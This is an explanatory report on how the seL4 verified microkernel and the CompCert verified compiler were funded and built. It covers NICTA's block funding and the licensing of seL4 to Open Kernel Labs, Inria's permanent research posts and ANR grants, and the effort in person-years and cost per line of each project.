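# Long-horizon funding of verified kernels and compilers: NICTA, Inria, AbsInt and DARPA

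## What are verified kernels and compilers, and what did the first ones cost?

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, and CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C. They were the first practical systems of their kind to carry a proof of correctness that a computer had checked step by step, a practice that computer scientists call formal verification. A team at NICTA, Australia's national institute for research in information technology, completed the seL4 proof in 2009. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert over much the same years at Inria, the French national institute for computer science and applied mathematics.

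Both projects needed years of salaries before anyone outside them could use the result. Researchers who want mathematical guarantees about AI systems now face a similar problem, so they can learn from who paid for these projects, on what terms, and what happened to the people when the money stopped. To do so, they need to know fairly exactly what the money paid for.

### Kernels, compilers and specifications

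A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted access to the hardware. It controls which program runs next, which memory each program may use and how programs exchange messages. Nothing protects the rest of the machine from a fault in the kernel, so a single bug there can do any amount of damage. Linux and Windows have millions of lines of code. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the essentials in privileged mode and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs, so it has only 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Its size mattered because the verification experts thought they could handle at most about 10,000 lines, according to *Operating System Verification for Real Use* (Heiser, 2008), a talk by one of the project's founders.

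A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. Compilers have bugs like any other program, and the worst bugs silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy called the compiler "a weak link in the chain" for anyone who proves things about source code, because one compiler bug can void every guarantee the proof gave.

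Proving a program correct requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes two specifications for the scheduler, the part of the seL4 kernel that picks the next thread to run. The top-level specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. The more detailed one requires it to search the queues in order of priority and take turns within each. The C code implements this with pointers and arrays. The team had to prove that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the top-level one does.

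This relation is called refinement. To prove it, the team defined which states of the lower layer correspond to which states of the upper one. They then showed that whenever the lower layer takes a step from a state that has a counterpart in the upper layer, the upper layer can take a step that leaves the two in corresponding states again. Together, the two refinements imply that any property of behaviour that holds for the top-level specification also holds for the C code.

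People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software in which a small trusted program automatically checks every step. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, and Leroy used Coq, since renamed Rocq. In the 2000s, a specialist still had to work out each proof and enter it piece by piece.

### What "proved correct" covers

For CompCert the central theorem fits on a line. Take any source program S, any compiled program C, and any observable behaviour B other than "going wrong". Then

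Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B together imply C ⇓ B,

where Comp is the compiler and ⇓ means "executes with behaviour". Behaviour here includes whether the program stops and every input and output along the way. So if the compiler produces code at all, and the source program does nothing undefined (such as reading past the end of an array), the compiled code does what the source code does. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem too, as Leroy cheerfully admits. The theorem excludes wrong code, and ordinary testing has to show that the compiler is any use.

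Under certain assumptions, the seL4 theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a call, whatever calls a buggy or malicious program makes. When Klein and colleagues presented the result in 2009, their opening slide read "0 bugs" with an asterisk and the note "conditions apply". They assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, cache management and hardware were correct, and they left out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a later proof that the kernel's binary code matches its C code, which removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct.

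The 2009 paper concedes that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. It replies that the specification is a third as long as the C code and much easier to reason about. That is true, but the specification can still be wrong. When the team later set out to prove that seL4 could keep information from leaking between programs, they found channels that surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The C code matched its specification, but the specification allowed the leaks, and whoever configures the system has to close them.

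CompCert also has parts that must be taken on trust. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, sorts such parts into formal models (of a processor, say), components with no formal model, and the tools that check the proof. Leroy's 2009 list had some of each: the definitions of C and of the target assembly language, the parser, the assembler and linker, and Coq itself. The parser no longer has to be trusted. One less obvious gap is that unproved code still expands the compiler's built-in instructions for copying memory, as Berard and Kreckel (2026) point out in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, a report on the use of CompCert in control systems for nuclear power plants.

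There is one good independent test of how much the gaps matter in practice. Regehr, Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to catch compilers producing wrong code. In a passage of their 2011 study that AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* reproduces, they report using about six CPU-years to test CompCert. The version then under development was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, and they found none of the middle-stage bugs that they had found in every other compiler. Random testing cannot show that no bugs remain, but this is about as well as any compiler has done at it.

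### Why an unfinished proof is hard to sell

By July 2008 the seL4 team had finished the refinement from the top-level specification to the detailed design, and Heiser could fairly call seL4 the most formally analysed general-purpose kernel in existence. The team had not yet linked the design to the C code, which is what customers run. Work on that link turned up 144 defects, on top of 16 that testing and student projects had already found. Most were slips such as typos, misreadings of the specification or a check against the wrong value, but many of the 144 could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

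The proof's structure makes the problem worse. Around 80% of the properties the team proved concern invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. One example is that a reference to a thread always leads to a real thread. The proof for each kernel call assumes all the invariants and must show that the call preserves them, so a single unproved call may break an invariant on which all the other proofs depend. Isabelle users mark unproved statements with the word "sorry", and the team counted these as an imperfect measure of progress. Strictly speaking, there was no theorem about the whole kernel until the count reached zero.

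In the late 1970s a group at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of Unix. They completed 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs in five person-years (a person-year is one person working full time for a year), but never produced a verified kernel. Heiser wrote in his slides that this put pressure on NICTA, because an unsuccessful multi-million-dollar project "doesn't look good" and some careers were on the line.

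Buyers will evidently pay for incomplete verification, however, when a certification scheme gives credit for it. One example, which Klein and colleagues discussed in 2014, is Green Hills' commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B. It passed a demanding security evaluation with a formal proof about a hand-written model of the kernel, and only a careful informal argument connected the model to the code. A new research kernel without a certificate has only its theorem to offer, so most of the proof's value depends on finishing the last tenth. An abandoned proof still yields bug discoveries, tools and trained people, which a research funder might want but a customer mostly does not.

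CompCert's team had more leeway. In 2009 its verified core had 14 passes, each of which translated or improved the program a little and had its own proof. Because the proofs of successive passes combine into a proof of the whole sequence, the team could leave out an optimisation whose proof was not ready and still have a complete verified compiler, though one that produced slower code. They could not leave out a translation step. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi Function Computer New Generation*, an aircraft-software developer who uses CompCert can replace some tests of the compiled code with proofs about the source code. This commercial benefit also depends on the full chain, because the developer would have to go back to testing if any translation step in between were unproved.

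### The effort, in person-years

The seL4 figures need some care, because several versions circulate. Klein and colleagues give the fullest breakdown in the 2014 paper, and it agrees with their 2009 one. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Nearly all of that went into a prototype in Haskell, a language close enough to mathematics for the proof assistant to read, and the C code itself took about two person-months. The proof took 20.5 person-years:

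- 9 on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, including a formal model of C
- about half a year on writing the specifications
- 8 on the refinement from the top-level specification to the detailed design
- 3 on the refinement from the design to C.

That makes 22.7 person-years in all. *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives "about 25 person years" for the same work. Toby (2015), a NICTA researcher, explained on the seL4 mailing list that people had often quoted 25 around 2012, and recommended the 2014 paper as the authority. The difference is small, and the 22.7 is itself an estimate, which the team describe as rough and conservative. They began to count hours week by week only for some of the later proofs.

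Over two-fifths of the proof effort went into things that were not specific to seL4. The team thought they could verify another similar kernel with 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development. Part of that reduction would come from reusing the tools. The rest would come from experience, since the kernel-specific proof work would fall from 11 person-years to 6. A funder only benefits from that experience if it has kept the people.

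The proof is also long. In 2009 it came to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, counting libraries and generated proofs, or some 23 lines for every line of C. It also needs repair when the kernel changes. Adding a faster way for programs to reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year because the change broke invariants throughout the kernel. The optimisation, security, binary and system-description proofs that followed up to 2013 took another 8.5 person-years, bringing the total to about 31.

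CompCert took much less effort than seL4. Leroy reports 42,000 lines of Coq and approximately 3 person-years of work, spread over about five calendar years. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of those lines, the language definitions 10%, and the correctness proof 76%, or between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler. One reason for the difference from seL4 is that Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own programming language so that he could reason about it directly, whereas the seL4 team first had to build a mathematical model of C and then reason about pointers and raw memory. Later accounts of a larger CompCert give about 100,000 lines and six person-years.

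### The cost per line

In a 2008 talk, Heiser put the cost of seL4 at A$4–5 million for the kernel and the proof together, or roughly A$460–575 for each of its 8,700 lines of C. He compared it with US$10,000 a line, given as the industry's estimate for certification at EAL6. That is the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. On these numbers, which people liked to repeat, the proof looks about twenty times cheaper than conventional assurance.

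The figure of US$10,000 a line is wrong, however. Klein and colleagues used it in 2009 to estimate a cost of $87 million for a kernel of seL4's size. In a footnote to their 2014 paper, they called it an "embarrassing typo" and corrected it to $1,000 a line, or about $8.7 million for a kernel of that size. The wrong figure had already appeared in Heiser's slides a year before the 2009 paper, along with a total of US$100 million calculated from it. With the corrected figure, seL4 cost about half as much per line as the conventional route, rather than a twentieth as much, which is still remarkable for a first attempt that also provided a stronger guarantee.

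Even the factor of two is uncertain. The calculation treats Australian and US dollars as equal, which slightly overstates the cost of seL4, but Heiser's estimate ran only to December 2008 and so omits the last seven months of work on the proof. Counting only the 7,500 lines that the proof covered raises the range to A$533–667 a line. The 2014 paper's figure of $362 a line is based on the cost of 22.7 person-years, which implies about $139,000 for each. Heiser's total implies A$176,000–220,000. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the cost of a person-year. Institutional overheads could account for the difference, but neither source confirms this, and the talk gives only a total, with no breakdown into salaries, students' time, equipment and overheads.

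The two figures also cover different things. EAL6 spending pays for a certificate that regulators and defence buyers recognise, but the scheme does not require a proof that extends to the code. NICTA paid for that proof and got no certificate, so a customer who needed both would have had to pay for an evaluation as well. The seL4 figure is the cost of an attempt that succeeded. Judging by the UCLA project and its successors, a funder in 2004 would have had to allow for a good chance of spending the same sum without getting a proof.

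### The dates, and the kinds of money

The dates below come mostly from the projects' own records, seL4's *History* and CompCert's news page. Some milestones have no single date. Wikipedia's *CompCert* gives 2005 as the project's official start, but Leroy's reference to the "last five years" in a 2009 paper suggests that work began earlier. The seL4 team's first public release, announced in Heiser's *Public release of seL4* (2011), contained the specification and a kernel that people could run, but not the source code. On commercial licensing, Comms Business' *Open Kernel Labs and NICTA to deliver verified microvisor* reported a plan to transfer the code and proofs to Open Kernel Labs, a company that already sold a related kernel. Heiser told Computerworld that the company hoped to have products by 2011.

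| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2004 (pilot); main work from April 2005 | 2005 officially; some work earlier |
| Proof complete | 29 July 2009, from specification to C code | By July 2009, from a large subset of C to PowerPC assembly; parser added May 2014 |
| First outside use | Public binaries February 2011; then military vehicles in a DARPA programme | Public release March 2008; Airbus trial published February 2012 |
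| First commercial licence | Transfer to Open Kernel Labs planned after the 2009 proof; open source from July 2014 | Inria's agreement with AbsInt, June 2014; on sale September 2015 |

CompCert took about nine years to go from its official start to a commercial licence. NICTA planned the main seL4 project, which followed a one-year pilot, to last three years from April 2005, but the C-level proof was still under way in July 2008. A standard three-year grant with no extension would have paid for most of the proof, but not for finishing it.

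Several kinds of funding could have covered that gap, and the two projects used different ones. One was licensing, in which the owner of software sells permission to use it, either to customers or to a company that deals with them. Licensing brings in no money until there is something to sell, so Inria's agreement with AbsInt, a German maker of tools for checking safety-critical software, came only after the proof.

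Under a programme contract, an agency pays for set deliverables within a time-limited programme. DARPA, the US military's research agency, uses such contracts and paid for the vehicles in which seL4 had its first demanding outside use.

A project grant pays for the work described in one proposal, usually for two to five years. Leroy's 2009 paper acknowledges such a grant from the Agence Nationale de la Recherche, the French research funding agency.

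A permanent post pays a researcher's salary with no end date, so the researcher can keep working on a problem after a grant runs out, as Leroy did at Inria.

Block funding goes to an institution for several years, and the institution decides how to divide it among projects. The Australian government funded NICTA this way, and NICTA chose to spend part of the money on seL4.

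## How did Australian government funding of NICTA pay for the seL4 proof?

The government gave NICTA block funding, so NICTA's own managers, rather than a minister, decided whether a verified kernel was worth A$4–5 million. The government wanted commercial results in return, and NICTA's efforts to produce them eventually led to it losing ownership of the kernel.

### What NICTA was

In 2001 the government began a competition to run a new national research centre for information and communications technology. Officials had spent about A$1.2 million on the process by June 2002, according to the Australian Senate's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2002), and four overseas professors helped advise on the choice. The competition led to the creation of National ICT Australia Limited (NICTA), a company whose founding members were the Australian National University, the University of New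 South Wales (UNSW) and the governments of New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory.

Ministers evidently thought that Australian research in the field lacked scale and direction. Richard Alston, the communications minister, told reporters that NICTA gave the country a focus it had never had. Brendan Nelson, the education minister, said Australia wanted to match the effort the United States had made over the previous decade. According to IT World Canada, which carried both remarks, the government expected research of the highest international standard, help in turning it into products, and about 500 new PhD places over ten years. NICTA was to put any profits back into research.

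The communications department and the Australian Research Council, which funds university research, promised A$129.5 million over five years. The council's share was A$62.5 million, and its annual payments rose from A$8.8 million in 2002–03 to A$24 million in 2005–06, so NICTA had time to hire before the largest payments arrived. The founding members promised another A$100 million, including A$20 million from New South Wales. Officials told the Senate that NICTA would start with researchers on loan from the two universities and then recruit the best people it could find, from overseas where possible.

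### Money promised years ahead

| Period | Federal money | Average per year | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years to June 2006 | A$129.5 million | A$26 million | by 2002 |
| July 2006 to June 2011 | A$249.5 million | A$50 million | May 2004 |
| July 2011 to June 2015 | A$185.5 million | A$46 million | May 2009 |
| July 2015 to June 2016 | A$42 million | A$42 million | August 2013 |

The dates in the last column probably mattered as much to the seL4 team as the amounts. IT World Canada's *Minister throws cash at ICT research* reported that the government announced an extension of A$251 million just before the pre-election budget of May 2004. The original funding still had two years to run. Ministers signed the resulting agreement in 2006, for A$249.5 million over five years. Government Technology's *$249.5 Million for World-Class ICT Center* gives the ministers' total for federal support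 as A$380 million over the ten years to 30 June 2011, which is within A$1 million of the sum of the two agreements.

The next renewal also came two years early. In the May 2009 budget, the government promised A$185.5 million over four years from July 2011, with payments falling from A$50 million in the first year to A$42.9 million in the last. The Australian Government's *Part 2* (2009), the budget paper listing these payments, shows the department and the research council paying equal shares.

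When the main seL4 project started in April 2005, the government had already announced another six years of funding for NICTA. This budget announcement was weaker than a signed agreement, which followed about two years later, but a manager who approved a difficult three-year project had little reason to fear that the institute would run out of money halfway through. NICTA lost that security in May 2013, when the government decided to phase out its funding, as The Register (2013) reported. A speaker quoted in ACT Hansard (2013), the record of the Australian Capital Territory's parliament, complained that in August the prime minister had "only belatedly" found another A$42 million, which paid for one extra year.

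State funding was useful but much smaller than federal funding. New South Wales gave an initial A$20 million, then A$25 million for 2007 to 2012. The Australian Government directory also lists Queensland, Victoria and at least eight universities among NICTA's supporters, so the federal figures understate its total budget.

### A pilot, then two teams

Heiser had started NICTA's research programme on embedded operating systems in 2003, and work on a verified kernel began in 2004 with a one-year pilot. Nobody knew whether kernel programmers and proof specialists could work on the same design without holding each other up, or how much effort a full proof would take, since nobody had ever finished one like it. Heiser reported in 2008 that the approach "seemed to work", and that the team had learned some lessons from the pilot and gained an idea of the overall effort. The three-year main project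 followed the pilot.

The main project was in effect two projects with separate leaders. Gerwin Klein, a new NICTA recruit, planned the proof and built a team of up to ten people in two cities. Kevin Elphinstone, who had recently joined UNSW, led a smaller team that designed and wrote the kernel. Heiser ran the group that both belonged to. He was also its "most demanding customer", according to NICTA's *Acknowledgements* web page.

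Heiser mainly worried that the teams would drift apart and the proof team would verify a kernel that nobody wanted to use. He wanted at least one person he could trust to understand both sides. Since such people were hard to find, he advised "bake your own": take an excellent systems programmer with some aptitude for mathematics and have Klein work with him for a year. That year's salary would not produce a theorem, so it would look odd in a grant proposal.

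The Haskell prototype helped for a similar reason. Haskell suited the proof assistant and was familiar to most kernel programmers at UNSW, which taught it to first-year students. The kernel team could also run real programs on the prototype in a simulator, which let them find awkward features of the design before anyone spent months proving things about them.

*L4.verified 3 years later* (Klein, 2012) describes how work passed between the teams. The proof team wrote the top-level specification only once the prototype was stable. They then began to prove the design correct and reported the faults they found to the kernel team. The kernel team wrote the C code very quickly because they had already made most of the decisions. The proofs overlapped in time.

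The proof and kernel teams worked in parallel, so the proof team often used a frozen copy of the kernel while the kernel team kept changing the real one. Somebody then had to reconcile the two versions. Heiser reported that repairing the proof after such changes sometimes took weeks and sometimes months.

The main project was originally due to end around April 2008. In July 2008, Heiser expected the team to finish in December and wrote that "no-one doubts that it will succeed". It did succeed, but seven months later than he expected. The project took four years and four months instead of three, and NICTA kept the team together throughout.

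NICTA's web page lists 18 people who worked on the proof at some point, including Heiser and several PhD students. The effort totalled 22.7 person-years over about five years, equivalent to between four and five people working full time. Most of the 18 must therefore have worked on it part-time or for only part of the period. An institute can move people on and off a project fairly easily because it has other work for them.

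### A little over one per cent

Heiser's estimate of A$4–5 million for the kernel and proof is 1.1–1.3% of the A$380 million that the federal government gave NICTA up to June 2011. This slightly understates seL4's share, because the A$380 million covers ten years and the A$4–5 million less than five. Over those years, seL4 cost about A$1 million a year, while federal funding averaged about A$50 million a year from mid-2006, so the share was nearer 2%, or somewhat less counting state and university money.

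On either figure, NICTA could afford to lose the money. If the proof had failed, the institute could still have shown ministers about 98% of its research. A funder with only one A$5 million programme would have had no other results to show, and would have been sensible to choose a safer project.

NICTA could spread its risk over dozens of projects, but the project's two leaders, Klein and Elphinstone, had committed several years to one theorem. Both were recent recruits, and Heiser said that careers were on the line. He also worried about how a failure would look for NICTA. A multi-million-dollar failure would bring bad publicity even if it were 1% of the budget.

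Even so, NICTA's managers seem to have supported the project steadily. The web page includes thanks to the executive team, who "believed in the project and supported it from the beginning", and a remark that this is not often seen in a research institution. NICTA's payment for the overrun is stronger evidence of that support, since acknowledgements tend to be polite.

The small share shows only that NICTA could afford this project, not that it was good at choosing risky ones. In a pair of blog posts, *Giving it away?*, Heiser (2012) called seL4 the biggest success in Australian computing research for a long time. If that is right, most of NICTA's other projects did less well, and a government that wanted another seL4 would have to pay for many of those too. One such success under block funding then costs between A$5 million and A$380 million, depending on how much the other projects were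 worth.

### How patient was NICTA?

Heiser's group did paid consulting while it worked on the proof. In May 2004 a lawyer from Qualcomm, a maker of mobile-phone chips, rang to ask about the licence of an older kernel called L4, which the group had adapted and released as open-source software. By September NICTA had a consulting contract. Heiser (2014), in *OK Labs Story (1)*, recalls that the work came to occupy about six full-time staff, and that the first phones containing L4 went on sale in Japan in the second half of 2006. The fees eventually became large enough to threaten NICTA's tax-free status.

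This income probably helped the group get more time for the proof, though Heiser does not say so. A group whose last kernel is shipping in phones can make a good case to its managers for another year of work on the next one.

The governments that paid NICTA looked at results of this kind. When New South Wales announced its A$25 million in April 2008, the minister, Ian Macdonald, cited an estimate by the state's development department that NICTA had brought New South Wales A$168 million in benefits over five years, or about A$8 for every dollar the state put in. Press reports also listed 60 patent applications and four new companies, including Open Kernel Labs. iTnews' *NICTA to receive $45 million from Iemma government* adds a forecast that the new money would bring a further A$219 million in benefits. The state was giving a favorable assessment of its own spending, so these numbers are better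 evidence of what NICTA had to produce to keep its funders happy than of the value of its work.

An unfinished proof adds nothing to any of them. David Skellern, NICTA's chief executive, said in the same announcement that the organisation's work was "not research for research's sake". The 2009 federal budget paper likewise says NICTA does research with "a view to the commercialisation of research through spin-out companies and technology ...". By 2013 NICTA had created almost a dozen companies. It expected A$10.8 million in commercial revenue for 2014–15, about a quarter of its federal funding for that year.

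NICTA had acted on these expectations early. In 2004, when it was two years old, it employed two entrepreneurs-in-residence to look for projects that could become companies. One of them visited Heiser as soon as word of the Qualcomm income spread. In *OK Labs Story (2)*, Heiser (2014) says he more or less told the visitor to go away, because he doubted anyone could make enough money selling operating systems. He changed his mind after other firms began to pay for work on L4. He thought NICTA was in a weak position in the negotiations over the new company because, as a young organisation, it "needed runs on the board".

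NICTA was patient in some ways but not others. It gave the researchers more time than it had planned, and nothing suggests that managers pressed them to stop with a half-finished result. But it was in a hurry to create companies, and it bargained away the rights to the proof years before the proof existed.

### Who owned seL4

Heiser is the main source for what followed, but he is not neutral. He co-founded Open Kernel Labs, held shares in it, and left in 2010 after the investors backed the chief executive against him. His descriptions of colleagues therefore deserve some caution. The dates and terms he gives are more reliable, and company announcements support several of them.

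Heiser (2014) recalls in *OK Labs Story (3)* that the engineers who worked on L4, almost all of them his former students, left NICTA to form the company on 1 January 2007. NICTA transferred its rights in the existing software, most of which was already open source. It also gave the company an exclusive licence to seL4 and its proof, both still under development, with an option to buy them outright once the company had raised enough investment. NICTA received shares in return. The company told LinuxDevices that it planned to ship a provably bug-free version of its own kernel by 2008.

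The licence was exclusive so that the start-up could attract venture capital. Most start-ups fail, so investors need a very large return on the few that succeed. They usually get it by selling the company to a buyer who wants full control of its technology. Heiser explained in 2012 that there would have been no investors without clean ownership of the technology. He also argued that NICTA's only alternatives were overseas companies. The people who made the decision were experienced. Skellern, for example, had co-founded a wireless chip company and sold it to Cisco.

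Heiser says that Open Kernel Labs acquired all rights to seL4 in its second round of investment, and that NICTA delivered the software and proof in 2010. Heiser (2014), in *OK Labs Story (7)*, says the new investors in that round were a US venture firm and the software company Citrix. On 15 January 2009, Open Kernel Labs (2009) announced a US$7.6 million round with investments from Citrix and a US firm, Chrysalis Ventures. If this was the same round, NICTA gave up ownership of the proof about six months before the team finished it.

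The company then did very little with seL4. It had needed products to sell in the meantime and had built them on the older technology. Heiser spent half his time there as chief technology officer and the other half at NICTA overseeing the proof, an arrangement he came to regard as a serious mistake. "We should have left seL4 out of the deal," he wrote in *OK Labs Story (4)* (2014). Two years earlier, when he was defending NICTA against press criticism and could not discuss what he knew as a director, he had called the deal reasonable, though he said the only sensible alternative was to make seL4 open source.

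Even a better-run company would have had trouble making money quickly. A manufacturer that adopts a new kernel has to redesign the most critical part of its own product, so it will test the kernel for a long time and try it first in less important products. Heiser's *OK Labs Story Epilogue* (2014) estimates that winning significant business from even one such customer takes about five years. Since the kernel and proof had already taken five years, the first substantial income would arrive about ten years after the start. That is twice the length of either of NICTA's first two funding agreements, and the company's investors did not want to wait that long.

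They sold the company to General Dynamics, a US defence contractor, in August 2012. General Dynamics (2012) did not disclose the price. According to Heiser (2014), in *OK Labs Story (9)*, the investors more or less got their money back and the holders of ordinary shares got nothing. NICTA presumably held ordinary shares, which it had received in exchange for a licence, so it would have made nothing from the sale. Heiser adds that the slides used to attract buyers never mentioned seL4 by name, although *MIT Technology Review* had listed it among the ten most important new technologies of 2011. The sellers apparently did not think seL4 was worth advertising, though General Dynamics may have known about it anyway.

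NICTA kept its researchers and everything they had since built on seL4. Heiser thought this was worth more than the code. The team had published the basics of its method, so other groups could in principle repeat the work, and he thought anyone who wanted to use a verified kernel would still do best to work with the people who had made one. He also hoped for jobs, because General Dynamics had said publicly that it would expand Open Kernel Labs' engineering office in Australia, but it closed the office in February 2014. The core engineers started a new firm, Cog Systems, which Heiser (2014) welcomed as a partner for NICTA in *RIP Open Kernel Labs, Welcome Cog Systems*.

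General Dynamics cared mostly about defence, but Heiser also wanted seL4 in pacemakers, insulin pumps and industrial robots, where the first products would be small and their prospects uncertain. In Computerworld's *NICTA pushes seL4 microkernel beyond drones*, he said NICTA had persuaded the company to release the kernel by arguing that wide use would help everyone and eventually bring General Dynamics business too. The code and proofs became open source on 29 July 2014, exactly five years after the team completed the proof. General Dynamics kept ownership. Anyone could use the kernel under the GNU General Public License, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code, and firms that didn't want to do this could buy a different licence from General Dynamics.

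Heiser (2014) pointed out in *Clarification on seL4 media reports* that seL4 was several years older than DARPA's programme and had been one of the main reasons for starting it. Some press coverage had credited DARPA with paying for the kernel.

According to the project's own history, proprietary ownership had held back adoption. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, similarly credit the open-source release with getting the kernel designed into a number of security- and safety-critical systems. They have an interest in saying so, and work on one of their examples, the DARPA vehicles, had begun before the release. But the five years before the release are fairly good evidence for their view. Open Kernel Labs had exclusive rights to the only kernel of its kind but no product based on it, while L4, which NICTA had given away, was in more than 1.5 billion devices by 2012.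 Heiser thought Qualcomm would almost certainly not have adopted L4 if it had not been open source.

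## How did permanent research posts at Inria sustain CompCert?

Xavier Leroy already had a permanent salary at Inria and didn't need approval to start CompCert, whereas NICTA's managers had to approve seL4 before anyone could start on it. In about 2004, Leroy used some spare time to find out whether he could prove anything useful about a compiler. Grants came later, once there was a project to describe.

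### What the post guarantees

A young researcher can enter Inria as a *chargé de recherche*, roughly an associate researcher. *I am joining Inria Grenoble in 2024 as a researcher* (matbesancon, 2023) explains that the researcher becomes a civil servant, with a salary range that the state sets nationally, and has no teaching duties. University lecturers in France also have permanent posts, but they have to teach.

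Permanent research posts at Inria are hard to get. Inria fills a fixed number of places at each centre through a national competition, and most applicants write a research proposal that shows how they would fit into a particular team. matbesancon spent most of a year on the process and thought applicants had almost no chance unless they talked to the teams months ahead.

Once they have a permanent post, researchers do not have to compete for their salaries again. matbesancon calls this "position-then-scaling", meaning the secure job comes first, and staff and budget come later if the researcher wants them. In many other systems, researchers must build a group, raise money and teach for years to show they deserve a permanent job. That makes it risky to spend two of those years on something that may not work.

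The post does not come with students, postdocs or engineers, and it does not guarantee promotion to the senior grade, *directeur de recherche*. Researchers have to fund temporary staff from other sources, mostly competitive grants. Inria's *The Gallium research team* records that Jean-Marie Madiot joined Leroy's team, Gallium, as a chargé de recherche, while Adrien Guatto joined as a postdoctoral fellow on a European Research Council project. Unlike Madiot's permanent post, Guatto's place depended on a grant.

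Inria organises its researchers into project-teams. By matbesancon's rough count, each has 4 to 15 permanent researchers and faculty. Inria Chile (2019) gives a typical total of about twenty people, including temporary staff. Several permanent members share a research goal and hire their own students, so a team does not depend on one professor's vision or money.

Inria's project teams are temporary. *Évolution de la procédure d’évaluation des équipes-projets Inria* (Canteaut, Clerc and Serrano, 2020) describes outside reviews every four years and refers to a 12-year limit. After each review, Inria's chief executive decides whether to renew the team or close it. If a team closes, its permanent staff keep their jobs and can regroup around another subject.

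Until 2020, each Inria team under review wrote about forty pages on its past four years. Its leader gave a 25-minute talk, and three experts, one from industry, questioned the members for two hours. For one review, Inria brought twelve experts to Paris for two days to assess the teams working on interaction and visualization (Inria, 2014). Canteaut and colleagues thought the results were often poor for so much effort. Many of the experts' reports contained little argument or information, and more than half the experts Inria approached declined to take part.

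Experts now review the teams mainly in writing. According to Inria's *Evaluation des équipes-projets*, each team suggests 15 reviewers and the organisers invite three of them. Reviewers chosen this way can spot a team that has done nothing for four years, but they are unlikely to stop a productive researcher from trying something odd.

### A problem from an aircraft manufacturer

Inria hired Leroy in the 1990s, after he had completed a doctorate in 1992 and a postdoc at Stanford. In *Creator of OCaml*, an interview with Peterman, he recalls people telling him that there was "no future in programming language research". They said industry had chosen C for good and he might do better in software engineering. He ignored them and became the main developer of OCaml, a programming language that began as a tool for symbolic computation and was later used in finance and aviation. He was still writing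 about program modules and compilation between 2002 and 2004, according to his publication list at the Collège de France.

OCaml led Xavier Leroy to CompCert indirectly. Dassault Aviation, which makes fighter planes and business jets, used the Caml family of languages for some of its internal tools, so Leroy knew Emmanuel Ledinot from its research and development group. In People of Programming Languages' *Interview with Xavier Leroy*, Leroy recalls that Ledinot complained about C compilers at a conference reception, "in 2003 maybe". Aviation rules required Dassault to check that its compiler introduced no bugs, which was extremely hard with a black box and harder still when the compiler rearranged the code to make it faster. Ledinot wondered whether somebody could prove something about the compiler instead.

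About a year later, Leroy had some free time. He defined a simple made-up language in Coq and tried to prove one optimisation correct. This was constant propagation, which replaces a calculation with its result when the compiler can compute it in advance. He was not yet planning a C compiler. The work "looked pretty good", and others at Inria, such as Yves Bertot, were interested too, so he decided to write and prove a whole back end, the half of a compiler that produces the processor's instructions. This was much harder. The proof came to perhaps 20,000 lines and was his first really big one in Coq.

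The trial was probably the cheapest part of the project, but it would have been the hardest to get a grant for, because Leroy had only a remark from a reception and no evidence that the idea would work. NICTA paid for a one-year pilot to answer the same sort of question about seL4. Its managers had to approve that pilot, whereas Leroy needed only some free time for his trial.

He also had a proof assistant for nothing. Gérard Huet, who had supervised his doctorate, began the work that led to Coq in the 1980s, and Inria had borne much of the cost of developing it since then. (NICTA did not have to pay for the development of Isabelle either.)

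### The grants and the people

The first grant came from the Agence Nationale de la Recherche (ANR). The ANR's *Edition 2005 du programme Sécurité, Systèmes embarqués & Intelligence Ambiante* (2005) lists CompCert as one of 20 projects, with Leroy as coordinator. His two partners were the computer science laboratory at CNAM (a public college in Paris) and a laboratory of the national research centre CNRS that specialised in proofs and programs. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much of the early cost the ANR covered.

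Inria's *Grants and contracts*, a page on the Gallium team's website, has the dates. These are the grants closest to the compiler:

| Grant | Funder | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | ANR | 2005–2008 | Formal verification of compilers |
| U3CAT | ANR | 2008–2012 | Analysis and proof of critical C programs |
| ASCERT | A French aerospace research foundation | 2009–2011 | High-assurance static analysers |
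| Verasco | ANR | December 2011–2015 | Verified static analysers; further work on CompCert |

Verasco's main purpose was to build a static analyser, a tool that looks for errors in a program without running it, and to prove it sound using the same formal definition of C as CompCert. In ANR's *Formally-verified static analyzers and compilers* (2011), Leroy also promised to bring CompCert closer to industrial use and to study what the aircraft industry would need before it could accept verified tools. The ANR gave €912,851 over 48 months to five partners, including Airbus. That is about €228,000 a year, which would have paid for a handful of students and postdocs but hardly for a compiler company.

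Only the CompCert and Verasco grants were explicitly for the compiler, and they were almost three years apart. From January 2009 to November 2011, the team still released ten versions, according to the chronology on CompCert's website. Some were minor, but the team also added support for x86, the processors in ordinary PCs, and for a larger part of C. The U3CAT and ASCERT grants were on related subjects and may have supported some of the same people, so the compiler was not entirely without grant money. But because the team had permanent posts, nobody had to dissolve it and hire a new one when the first grant ended.

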